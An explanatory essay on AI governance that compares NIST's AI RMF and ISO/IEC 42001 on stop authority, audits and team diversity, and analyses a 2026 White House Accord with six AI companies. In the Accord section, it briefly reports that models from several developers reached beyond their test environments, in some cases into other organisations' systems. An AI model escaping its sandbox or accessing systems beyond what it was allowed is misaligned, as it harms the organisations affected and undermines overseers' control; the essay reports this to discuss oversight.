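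NIST's strongest provisions on stopping a system are in the Manage function rather than Govern. Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to disengage or deactivate a system whose behaviour is inconsistent with its intended use. The Playbook's pages on Govern 1 include a related question about whoever receives a concern: "Do they have authority to modify, limit, or stop the use of the AI?" This is probably the best question in the document, but it appears as an optional documentation item under the retirement of old systems.

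ISO/IEC 42001 has no clause that plainly requires an organisation to give someone the power to refuse deployment. Control A.6.2.5 requires the organisation to have a deployment plan and to ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment. The guidance lists management approvals and sign-offs as examples of such requirements. An organisation could therefore conform even if its head of product approved their own releases.

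An auditor can test this authority before a crisis by asking for a drill. For example, if an employer's head of recruitment is supposed to be able to suspend the hiring tool, the auditor can ask them to try it on a Friday evening. The authority is mostly nominal if only the vendor can disable the tool, or if suspending it would leave 10,000 applications with nobody to read them. The organisation therefore needs an acceptable fallback for when the tool is suspended. The auditor should also ask who can reverse the suspension and whether that person has to give written reasons.

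### Three layers of review

Internal auditors check the policy, the inventory, the log and the release decisions against what people did. ISO/IEC 42001 is firmest on this point. It requires audits at planned intervals, auditors chosen so that the audit is objective and impartial, and results that go to the relevant managers. The organisation must then correct each failure to meet the requirements and consider whether to remove its cause. NIST has nothing as definite, though Govern 1.5 calls for periodic review of the risk management process, with clear roles. The last three internal audits can show an outside reader whether the organisation fixes the problems its auditors find. It is not fixing them if the same finding comes back every year and the correction is always "staff reminded of the policy".

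Unlike internal auditors, a board of directors can overrule and replace the chief executive. NIST says that organisations "can" set up board committees for AI risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires regular reviews by top management, but they may be the same people who wanted the release. The relevant records are the papers the board received and the minutes of its decisions. An auditor can compare the papers with the original test report to check whether important details were lost. A finding that the tool rejects people with career gaps three times as often can reach the board as "some disparities, under review" after two rounds of summarising by people who only meant to be brief.

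An outside audit depends mainly on the agreed scope and the auditor's access to evidence. Auditors of an ISO/IEC 42001 management system sample records and interview staff, then decide whether the organisation conforms. The certificate may cover only one product line or office, so a customer needs to read its scope. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, and the general rules for certification bodies restrict them from certifying a management system they recently helped to design. Measure 1.3 in the NIST framework is much looser, since an organisation can use outside assessors or its own experts, provided the experts were not the system's front-line developers.

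### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) lists the company signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; and Elon Musk for xAI, part of SpaceX. The Accord covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. The Accord followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems.

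Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the document almost clause by clause. It commits each company to four layers:

- **Internal controls** that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
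- **An internal team** with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** who assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Only the controls deal directly with a model's behaviour, and the other three layers are about who checks whom. In 2021, ITI wanted NIST to leave governance out of the first version of its framework. Five years later, an administration that dislikes AI regulation and six of the industry's largest companies wrote a short list of safety commitments, most of them about governance. The Accord is firmer on the board committee than NIST or ISO/IEC 42001 because it calls for independent directors.

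But the Accord takes a narrow view of governance. Webindia123's account contains nothing about team diversity or complaints from people harmed by a system. The public's role is mainly to be reassured, since the four layers are meant to give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. This narrow view fits the dangers the Accord names. A chemical weapon or a hacked hospital can harm people who have no dealings with the developer, and an appeals process would be a poor remedy for either. The Accord would do nothing for the rejected job applicants, though, so nobody should cite it as a substitute for the wider list of provisions in NIST's framework.

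The account also does not mention an explicit power to stop a release. The internal team and the board committee have to see that problems are "remediated". Delaying a model is one way to do this, but so is releasing it and patching it a month later, which a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to do.

### Dates, auditors and enforcement

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the White House published some after its AI task force met the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same date, it will announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, since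 each company "will aim" to have its independent committee meet by that date to review compliance.

Hiring an auditor is easier than setting deadlines and defining what must be monitored. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

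The order is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to be audited against. The auditor might usefully spend that month learning how the company works. But the company might also ask for help writing the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing their own advice.

Avani Desai (2026) raised a similar worry in *Schellman CEO* in November, arguing that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An assessment firm could agree to a narrow scope, test controls it had helped to design and issue a favourable report, which customers might mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wanted assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose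 commercial relationships, publish their methods and submit their work to outside review.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. The argument still seems worth considering on its merits, because anyone can check whether the Accord defines independence. The proposed remedy, accreditation, deserves more suspicion because it would tend to favour established audit firms, which know a lot about controls and evidence but may know less about how a frontier model behaves under attack. Desai acknowledges that both kinds of expertise are necessary.

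Qualifications may also matter less than who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked their work with repeat measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants went on to pollute less.

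The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. Assessing a frontier model also takes far more judgement than measuring a chimney's emissions, which could make a lenient auditor harder to catch. But under the Accord each company hires its own auditor, which looks a lot like the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund and let a third party assign the auditors. This would cost them little more, though they would give up some control.

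The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no stated consequences for a company that does none of this. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed it, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The signatories did accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

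The dates have some value even without penalties. From 1 January 2027, any journalist or customer can ask each company who its auditor is, what the auditor may look at and who can read the report. Before December, a company could always answer that the work was in progress.

### Committees that never change a decision

All of these arrangements can exist and still have no effect. A committee can meet every month, read its papers, keep careful minutes and approve everything. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt formal structures partly because other people expect to see them, and protect their everyday work by keeping it separate from those structures. This separation, called decoupling, makes audits of paperwork unreliable.

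A review committee can be ineffective without anyone acting in bad faith. It may receive the papers the night before, after the marketing department has announced the release date. Its members may work for the executive who wants the release. It may have the right to advise but not to refuse, or its remit may cover only new models when the risky change is an update to an old one. An auditor using a checklist could miss these problems because the committee would have a remit and a full set of minutes.

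A better test is whether the committee has ever cost the organisation anything. An auditor could count:

- releases that reviewers refused, delayed or approved only with conditions
- launches that a team changed or withdrew before the meeting because it expected a refusal
- occasions when an executive overruled the reviewers, with the executive's name and reasons
- days between an internal warning and a written answer from somebody with power to act

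The second item is included because a count of refusals alone can mislead. Teams that know the rules well will stop bringing bad proposals, so an effective committee will refuse very few. The drafts should still show the committee's influence, because teams that take it seriously will improve their proposals between the first version and the meeting.

It is also hard to judge a committee by its record when it has reviewed few releases. Suppose an effective committee would change one release in ten. The chance that it would review 40 releases and change none is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5 per cent, so an auditor who saw that record could reasonably suspect a rubber stamp. With only five releases, the chance is 59 per cent, and a clean record is almost no evidence either way. A company that releases a handful of major models a year is closer to the second case, so its auditor has to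 read the individual decisions. A single delay that set the company back a month against a competitor is better evidence of an effective committee than a dozen conditions nobody minded.

Any of these signs would become less reliable once companies knew that auditors were counting them, because a release committee could easily refuse something trivial every quarter. It would be harder to fake a response to a planted problem, such as a release proposal containing a known fault that the board had authorised somebody to insert. Companies already send their staff fake phishing e-mails for much the same reason, and it would be reasonable to test release committees in a similar way.

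### What certification did in other fields

Companies have used management system standards for decades to control pollution and workplace injuries. Researchers can therefore compare certified and uncertified sites, but a simple comparison could overstate the standards' effect because well-run organisations may be more likely to seek certification.

Suppose certified factories have 3 injuries per 100 workers a year and uncertified ones have 4.8, a gap of 1.8. Before any factory was certified, the rates were 4 and 5, so 1 injury of that gap is due to selection. The certified group then improved by 1 and the uncertified group by 0.2, so the certificate can plausibly account for at most 0.8 of the gap, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

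In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) separated the effect of certification from the tendency of safer workplaces to seek it. They linked certification companies' records for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced, to US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification tended to be safer beforehand, and after certification their injury and illness cases fell by about 20 per cent compared with similar uncertified workplaces.

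That is a substantial effect for a standard that is mostly procedures, and it is the best reason to think governance provisions can do more than produce documents. The main weakness is that employers supply the injury data, so some of the fall could reflect less reporting rather than fewer injuries. But certified workplaces might instead report more carefully than before, which would hide part of a real improvement.

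Potoski and Prakash found something similar for ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they examined more than 3,700 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that certified facilities complied better with the law. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they examined about 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their toxic emissions faster. Because facilities choose whether to certify, they first modelled which ones would join and then estimated the effect of joining. This method can't fully correct for influences missing from the data, such as a plant manager whose concern about pollution could lead a facility both to certify and to pollute less.

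The "weak sword" in their title aptly describes ISO 14001, which relies on outside audits but does not require facilities to publish the results. The audits apparently had some effect even without publication. This is mildly encouraging for the Accord, whose four layers, as reported, do not include publishing the audits either.

An average can hide a lot of variation, however. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) compared facilities that all held an ISO 14001 certificate. Those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. Auditors had evidently certified some facilities that hadn't changed their daily practice very much. The comparison doesn't prove that implementation caused the difference, because good managers might have produced both the careful implementation and the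 lower pollution. But it does show that a certificate gives customers little indication of how well a facility has implemented the standard.

### From factories to AI

These results only partly apply to AI. Injuries happen to the organisation's own workers, on its own site, and US employers generally have to record them and pay compensation. Emissions affect neighbours, but the facilities in these studies were subject to pollution laws and had to report what they released. In both cases the law had made the harm visible and expensive, and the standard helped organisations reduce a number they already tracked. An employer whose hiring tool wrongly rejects 300 people may have no such number, so the same procedures could easily achieve less.

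It also matters whether certification remains voluntary. While it is voluntary, better-run organisations are more likely to get certified, so the certificate helps a customer choose between two suppliers even if certification changed nothing about how they are run. If a government made every organisation get certified, customers would lose that signal, and the only remaining benefit would be any improvement certification causes. That improvement might also be smaller, since reluctant organisations are the most likely to do the minimum.

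ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023, so even its earliest adopters have less than three years of records. The NIST framework is a year older, but it has no certification scheme, so a researcher would have to work out who uses it and which outcomes they adopted. A study of either would also need to be large. Suppose 10 per cent of organisations have a serious AI failure each year and certification reduces this to 8 per cent, the same 20 per cent improvement as in the injury study. Researchers would need roughly 3,200 certified organisations and as many uncertified ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference in a single year.

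They would also have to decide who counts the failures. An organisation with good governance looks harder for problems and keeps better logs, so its own records may make it seem to be getting worse. Counts from regulators, courts or outside testers would avoid this, but would miss failures that no outsider notices. A cheaper study could record how often reviewers inside organisations delayed or refused a release before and after certification. This wouldn't measure harm, but if the number didn't change, the new procedures probably hadn't given anyone the power to stop a release.

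## Who should be on the team

A reviewer can only use the power to stop a release after somebody has noticed a problem. The imaginary employer's hiring tool marks people down for gaps in their employment, and engineers who have never taken a career break might not see a problem with that. Provisions on team composition are meant to involve somebody who would notice it.

Most of these provisions ask for a "diverse" team, which can mean at least four things. Diversity of disciplines means that the members have different training, such as an engineer, a statistician and an employment lawyer. Experience of the setting means that some members know how the system will affect people in practice, either because they work in that setting, like a recruiter, or because they have faced such decisions themselves, like somebody who has applied for jobs after five years of caring for a parent. Demographic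 diversity means that members differ in sex, age, ethnicity and similar characteristics. Independence means that some of the people who assess the system did not build it and do not answer to those who did.

One person can bring a team expertise, personal experience, independence and demographic diversity, but the reasons for wanting each are different. A lawyer knows things an engineer hasn't studied, and a carer returning to work has experienced hiring as an applicant. An independent tester may know less about the tool than its developers do, but has less to lose if it fails. The case for demographic diversity is the most disputed, because it depends on how closely people's sex or ethnicity is related to what they know, or on how their presence changes a discussion.

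### What the standards ask for

Govern 3.1 in the NIST framework calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about AI risks. NIST lists demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds only as examples of diversity, so an organisation could claim to meet Govern 3.1 with whichever kind it already has. Govern 3.1 also doesn't require the team to have any power over the decisions it informs.

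Under Map 1.2, the people who work out a system's context should reflect "demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise", and the organisation should document their participation. In hiring, the user is the recruiter, so it's unclear whether this expertise includes knowing what it is like to be an applicant. Under Measure 1.3, assessments should involve assessors who were not front-line developers. Affected communities should also be consulted, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an employer with a high risk tolerance could decide that consulting them wasn't necessary.

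NIST's Playbook chapter *Govern* adds practical suggestions, such as hiring policies that lead to both demographic and professional diversity, and outside experts to fill gaps in the staff's experience. It warns that an organisation's unstated incentives can override the benefits of a diverse team if senior leaders are not committed to it. For example, colleagues whose bonuses depend on a launch date might ignore a recruiter who objects to a feature the week before.

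ISO/IEC 42001 treats team composition mainly as a question of competence. The guidance on control A.4.6, which the consultancy AvISO reproduces, lists data scientists, people who oversee AI systems, specialists in safety, security and privacy, and experts in the relevant field. It also mentions demographic groups "related to data sets used to train machine learning models", but only where including them is a necessary part of the system's design. For example, a company building a speech recogniser for older people might need older people on the project. This is a much narrower reason than NIST's.

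| Meaning of "diverse" | Whom the employer might involve | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplines | A statistician and an employment lawyer | Govern 3.1, Map 1.2 | Clause 7.2 (competence); guidance on A.4.6 |
| Experience of the setting | A recruiter and someone who returned to work after a break | Govern 3.1, Map 1.2 | Guidance on A.4.6 (experts in the field) |
| Demographic background | People of different sexes, ages and ethnic groups | Govern 3.1, Map 1.2 | Guidance on A.4.6, as an optional example |
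| Independence | A tester who does not report to the tool's developers | Measure 1.3 | Clause 9.2 (internal audit) |

An organisation cannot exclude clause 9.2, which makes independence look firmest in the ISO column, but the clause only loosely matches Measure 1.3. When NIST compared the two documents, it paired Measure 1.3 with the internal audit programme, among other provisions. Internal auditors have to be impartial about whether the organisation follows its procedures, which is different from testing whether the hiring tool works. The tool's own developers could do all the testing, and an impartial auditor could then confirm that they had followed the procedures.

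The EU's AI Act leaves diverse development teams to voluntary codes of conduct, so none of these texts makes demographic diversity compulsory.

### Which of two teams is more diverse?

An organisation that has chosen demographic diversity may still not know how to measure it. In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) distinguish three concepts of diversity that people often confuse.

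Suppose a population has four ethnic groups. Group A makes up 40 per cent of it, and groups B, C and D make up 20 per cent each. Members of A have long held most of the senior jobs, while employers have long shut out members of D. One team of ten has six people from A, two from B and two from C. Another has two from B, two from C and six from D.

An egalitarian concept of diversity measures only balance within the team. A common measure is Blau's index, which is one minus the sum of the squared shares. Both teams score 1 − (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.56, so they are equally diverse. A representative concept measures how closely the team matches a reference population. The team with six As would have to swap two members to match the population and the team with six Ds would have to swap four, so the team with six As is more diverse. A "normic" concept measures how far the team departs from the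 dominant group, and by that measure the team with six Ds is clearly more diverse.

Each answer follows from a reasonable idea of what diversity is for, such as equal participation, democratic representation or correcting past exclusion. But Govern 3.1 does not specify one, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same team. The Playbook leans towards representation in one documentation question, about efforts to recruit a workforce that reflects "the community impacted by the AI system". The employer still has to choose that community, which could be everyone who applied, everyone the tool rejected, or everyone who might have applied, and these groups may have quite different make-ups.

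### How a mixed team might do better

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe two main ways social diversity could improve a group's work. The simpler one is that people with different backgrounds may know different things and approach problems differently. This helps most with difficult, open-ended tasks where no single person has all the relevant abilities. It helps little when the task is easy or consists of prescribed steps. It also works only if people from different backgrounds differ in relevant knowledge, which they may not.

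Diversity can also improve a team's discussions, even when no member knows anything unusual. People who see their colleagues as similar to themselves tend to assume they all have the same information, so they leave things unsaid. They also feel more pressure to agree and check one another's claims less carefully. Visible differences can weaken these tendencies. In one line of experiments that Fazelpour and De-Arteaga cite, socially diverse groups got more answers right but felt less comfortable and less certain about them. A company that judged its teams by asking members how well a meeting went could therefore draw the wrong conclusion.

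The results are much less consistent outside the laboratory. Reviews that combine many studies find overall effects ranging from positive to slightly negative. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report better results where power is more equal and leaders support people from marginalised groups, and they warn that adding such people to a team without this support may set them up to fail. They also expect diverse groups to take longer to reach agreement in some cases. The extra time can make the group's conclusions more reliable, but it is a real drawback for a business in a hurry.

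Philosophers who argue that marginalised people can see some things more clearly give some support to choosing people for experience rather than for demographic characteristics alone. They generally think that belonging to a group makes a certain understanding more likely, but that a person still has to engage with the issue. A woman who has never taken a career break may have no particular insight into the hiring tool's fault, while a man who spent five years as a carer may spot it at once.

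### An experiment with 400 engineers

NIST's 2021 summary of the comments it received included a claim that diversity is among the most important factors in a team's ability to confront bias. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an unusually direct test of part of that claim.

About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's performance in maths from the kind of details that appear on a job application. Roughly four-fifths were attending a machine learning bootcamp at a research university, where the task was a graded assignment. The others were freelancers with almost four years of experience on average. Women made up 29 per cent of the engineers, and Black and Latino people about 5 per cent. The engineers applied their programs to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, producing 8.2 million predictions in all.

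The researchers had these people's real test scores from an OECD survey of adult skills, so they could measure each program's errors, which employers can rarely do for applicants they reject. They also used the programs to score pairs of candidates who differed only in gender.

They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- One group got biased training data, with realistic gaps in who was included. An employer's records have a similar problem when they cover only the people it hired.
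- Another got training data without this problem.
- A third got the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth got the biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for gaps in a sample.

Within each group, the researchers also varied the incentives for accurate predictions.

Biased data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, since those who received it worked longer and responded more strongly to the incentives. This matters for the scope of standards because effort, unlike data quality, is not a technical matter. A standard that required better data might also lead engineers to put in some extra effort.

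The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and the group's programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. An organisation that e-mails guidance to its engineers and records that they received it may therefore achieve nothing, or do slightly worse than if it had sent a one-sentence reminder.

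Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities, or people who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim in NIST's summary, in which diverse teams confront bias better because their individual members write fairer programs. If that were so, the study should have shown some sign of it, at least for women. The evidence is much weaker for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 20 of the 400.

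But the experiment doesn't test the whole claim. The engineers worked separately, and the researchers estimated how a team would perform by combining finished programs, so the engineers couldn't change each other's minds. The researchers had also already decided what to predict, which data to supply and what counted as success. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga emphasize those earlier decisions. In one of their examples, similar software for predicting loan defaults could help a lender offer support to struggling borrowers or shame them on social media. A diverse team might object to the shaming before anyone wrote any code, and an experiment on the code wouldn't capture that effect.

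NIST's Playbook lists both papers among its references for Govern 3.1. Neither straightforwardly supports the idea that a demographically diverse team is better at managing AI risk.

### What averaging can fix

Cowgill and colleagues did find one benefit of demographic diversity. People in the same demographic group, particularly the same gender, were more likely to make similar prediction errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy more than averaging two men's.

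A little algebra shows why, and also why this does nothing about bias. Suppose each of two programs has the same systematic error b, for example because both learned from the same faulty records. Each also has a random error with variance s², and the correlation between the two random errors is r. If we average the two predictions, the random part has variance (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, which simplifies to s²(1 + r)/2. The systematic part is still b. The mean squared error of the average is therefore:

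b² + s²(1 + r)/2

With s² = 1, a single program has a variance term of 1. Averaging two programs lowers it to 0.90 if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 0.75 if the correlation is 0.5. (These correlations are invented.) Adding one less similar partner can therefore help more than adding many similar ones. If an organisation kept adding engineers whose errors all had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, the variance term would never fall below 0.80, which is still higher than the 0.75 from two engineers with a correlation of 0.5.

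But b² is the same in every case. If b is also 1, choosing the less similar partner reduces the total from 1.90 to 1.75, while better data that halved b would reduce it to 1.15. The 300 applicants who wrongly missed the shortlist did so entirely because of b. If the employer's records lead both programs to mark down career gaps, their average will mark them down too. Averaging would help only if the two engineers' biases differed and partly cancelled out, and the experiment gives no reason to expect women's programs to be biased in the opposite direction to men's.

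An organisation also gets the benefit only if it builds more than one model and combines them, and many teams build just one. If it builds several, it can measure how similar their errors are and combine those whose errors are least alike, without knowing anything about who wrote the models.

### Students and a lending system

Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, looked at an earlier stage of the work, when people decide which features to build. They gave 27 pairs of software engineering students a list of 24 proposed features for a bank's AI lending system. Eight would make the system fairer, such as one that considered other evidence about customers with little credit history. Eight risked making it unfair, such as one that flagged applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The other eight were neutral. The pairs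 discussed the features and gave each one a priority from 1 ("do not implement") to 4.

At least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ in 13 of the pairs, and both students identified as heterosexual in the other 14. The researchers counted an error when a pair gave a fair feature a 1 or a risky feature a 4. They report 2.15 errors per pair for the LGBTQ-diverse group and 2.29 for the other group, or about 28 and 32 errors in total.

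This difference is too small to mean anything, and the paper's other figures do not quite match it. If every pair rated every feature, the averages for the remaining ratings imply 29 errors in the diverse group and 31 in the other. That is 2.23 per pair against 2.21, so the diverse pairs did very slightly worse.

The gap was clearer in outright rejections. The diverse pairs gave a 1 to an average of 5.23 of the eight risky features, compared with 4.29 for the other pairs, who more often gave them a hesitant 2 or 3. But the non-diverse pairs gave top priority to more of the fair features, averaging 2.21 against 1.69. The paper's title describes only half of this pattern, in which the diverse pairs were firmer about preventing harm and the others were keener on features that promote fairness.

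Even the gap in rejections could be due to chance. If we treat all the ratings of risky features as independent, groups that did not really differ would show a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because each pair's eight ratings are not independent. Magalhães and colleagues ran no such tests because they considered the sample too small, and they do not claim that the results generalise to professionals.

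The grouping also makes the results hard to interpret. The researchers paired the students at random, but they collected demographic details after the task and then chose to study sexual orientation because it gave two groups of similar size. The groups may have differed in other ways, such as gender or interest in fairness. A pair in which both students were LGBTQIA+ would also count as diverse, so the study compares pairs with and without an LGBTQIA+ member, not mixed pairs with uniform ones. Any difference might come from individual students' views rather than from the mix within a pair. Visible difference may also have had little effect on discussion, since the students didn't have to tell their partners their orientation.

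The study's design is more useful than its results. Giving a team a list of features with known problems hidden in it is an easy way to find out what the team notices, and it could work just as well with professional teams, or with teams that differ in discipline or experience.

### When one person is enough

Many people who shape an AI system are not on the development team. Raters label examples of acceptable and unacceptable output, and red teams attack the system to find its weaknesses. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga say diversity can also matter among crowdworkers who label data, but how much it matters depends on how the organisation uses their answers.

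Suppose 10 per cent of people recognise a phrase as a serious insult and the rest see nothing wrong with it. If a company picks five raters at random, the chance that at least one of them recognises the insult is 41 per cent. But if the company labels the phrase by majority vote, at least three of the five must recognise the insult for it to be labelled as one, and the chance of that is under 1 per cent. Reserving one place for somebody who recognises the insult raises the chance only to about 5 per cent, because that person will usually be outvoted four to one.

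The same five people would be far more likely to catch the insult as a red team, because a red team reports anything that any member finds. The chance of catching it is 41 per cent with random members and close to 100 per cent with the reserved place. Composition therefore matters most where one person's observation is enough to trigger action. An organisation that recruits a varied panel and then takes a majority vote throws away information it has gathered. It could instead record how the raters disagreed and have somebody look at the phrases that only a minority objected to.

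Averaging reduces random errors, but it also dilutes a rare insight much as it dilutes a rare mistake. If one engineer realises that career gaps are a bad predictor, the team needs to hear the argument and decide whether it is right, rather than average that view with those of four colleagues who haven't thought about it.

NIST's Playbook puts independence first for red teams, describing them as outside experts or staff who are independent of the system's developers. The evidence for independence is better than the evidence for demographic diversity. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, auditors reported far more honestly after several changes made them less dependent on the plants they audited. But independence can conflict with experience of the setting, since an outside tester may not know, for example, that a company's recruiters never look beyond the first page of results. The practical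 solution is to give the tester access to people who know the setting, without giving those people control over the report.

This problem is harder for small firms. In a company of five, one founder may be an engineer, a former recruiter and a parent who returned to work, and so bring both a technical discipline and experience of the setting. But the founder can't be independent of their own product, so the firm may have to pay an outsider for an independent view.

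### The instruction to remove diversity from the framework

In its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF. According to NIST, the revision is to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, describes the instruction alongside the plan's changes to government purchasing. Under the plan, AI systems the government buys should reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". Its broader aims included cutting red tape and protecting free speech. The concern about truth fits a chatbot's output fairly well, but it is harder to apply to Govern 3.1, which covers who discusses a system's risks rather than a model's output.

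A better argument for the change than the one about truth is that advice to seek demographic diversity takes a side in a dispute about employment policy, and a federal framework has some authority even when it is voluntary. NIST would need good evidence to justify the advice as risk management, and the two experiments above do not provide it. An employer that took the advice too literally and hired people because of their race or sex could also break US discrimination law.

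The weakness of this argument is that a strict demand for proof would also remove most of the provisions on governance, since there is no settled evidence that adopting the framework as a whole makes organisations safer. The strength of the evidence does not explain why the White House singled out three topics.

Samir Jain of CDT objected that there was "no reason to weaken" the framework by removing references to real risks of AI. This objection seems stronger against deleting misinformation than against deleting DEI, because the framework treats DEI as a way of managing risks rather than as a risk. A more direct objection to deleting DEI is that readers use the framework as a list of things to think about. If it no longer mentions demographic background, a team may be slower to ask whether the tool treats some groups worse.

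The industry groups that Andrews quotes welcomed the plan for reasons unrelated to the make-up of teams. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce liked its approach to permits, energy and conflicting state laws, and BSA praised NIST's continuing role in setting standards. The Chamber had recommended multidisciplinary teams in 2021, and companies could keep such teams under almost any version of the new wording.

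NIST has still not finished the revision more than 16 months after the instruction, almost as long as it took to write the original framework. It appears not to have published a draft by early December 2026. The 2023 text remains available with its diversity provisions intact, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the framework.

NIST is also still building on the old version. In April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile that would apply the framework to critical infrastructure. The agency's web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was using the administration's new name for the technology by 30 September 2026, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its original title.

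### What could survive the revision

The effect on teams will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. In the framework's Core, the full phrase about diversity, equity and inclusion appears only in the heading of Govern 3. On a narrow reading, NIST could rewrite that heading and leave Govern 3.1 almost as it is, but on a broad reading it could delete Govern 3 altogether. That would also remove Govern 3.2, which covers the roles of people who oversee AI systems. Hardly anyone would want to lose that provision, and it has nothing to do with demographics.

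As a middle option, NIST could ask for a team with "a range of disciplines, experience and expertise" and drop the words "diverse" and "demographics" from both Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2. The independence requirement in Measure 1.3 should stay in any version, because it does not mention diversity and the White House has since asked AI companies to hire independent auditors.

Experience of the setting would probably remain a criterion too, and it could provide much of what people expect from demographic diversity. The employer could still look for somebody who has returned to work after a long break. That person would be more likely to be a woman, but the employer would be choosing them for what they know about career gaps. If nobody on the staff has the relevant experience, the framework's provisions on feedback from outside the team, in Govern 5.1, could serve a similar purpose.

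Explicit demographic diversity is the only meaning that seems unlikely to remain. The loss might be modest for the hiring tool if NIST keeps Measure 2.11, on evaluating fairness and bias, which the instruction does not name. The employer would still have a reason to test whether the tool treats women or older people worse, even if the framework no longer covered whether any of them had helped to build it. The results of Cowgill and colleagues suggest that this testing protects against biased predictions better than a demographically diverse team does.

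The loss would be greater when nobody thinks to run the right test. A team can compare results for men and women because sex is a familiar category and often appears in the data. It is less likely to compare people with and without career gaps, or people who do and don't use a screen reader, unless somebody suggests it.

### Requiring a composition or a result

A standard could require a team to include certain people, or it could require a result and let the organisation choose the members. The first kind of requirement is easy to check from a staff list, but its main weakness is that someone can be on the list without taking part. The employer could add an employment lawyer to the team's mailing list and never invite them to a meeting. Demographic requirements also raise a privacy problem. Magalhães and colleagues avoided asking about sexual orientation before the task partly because people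 may not want to disclose it, and an auditor would have no more right to know than the researchers did.

Requirements on a tool's results address what matters more directly than requirements on who builds it. If a hiring tool's scores predict performance equally well for people with and without career gaps, applicants have little reason to care who designed it. But a requirement on results covers only the results that somebody has specified. Requiring accurate predictions would not have helped with the lender that used its predictions to shame borrowers, because the software could have predicted defaults perfectly and still been used that way.

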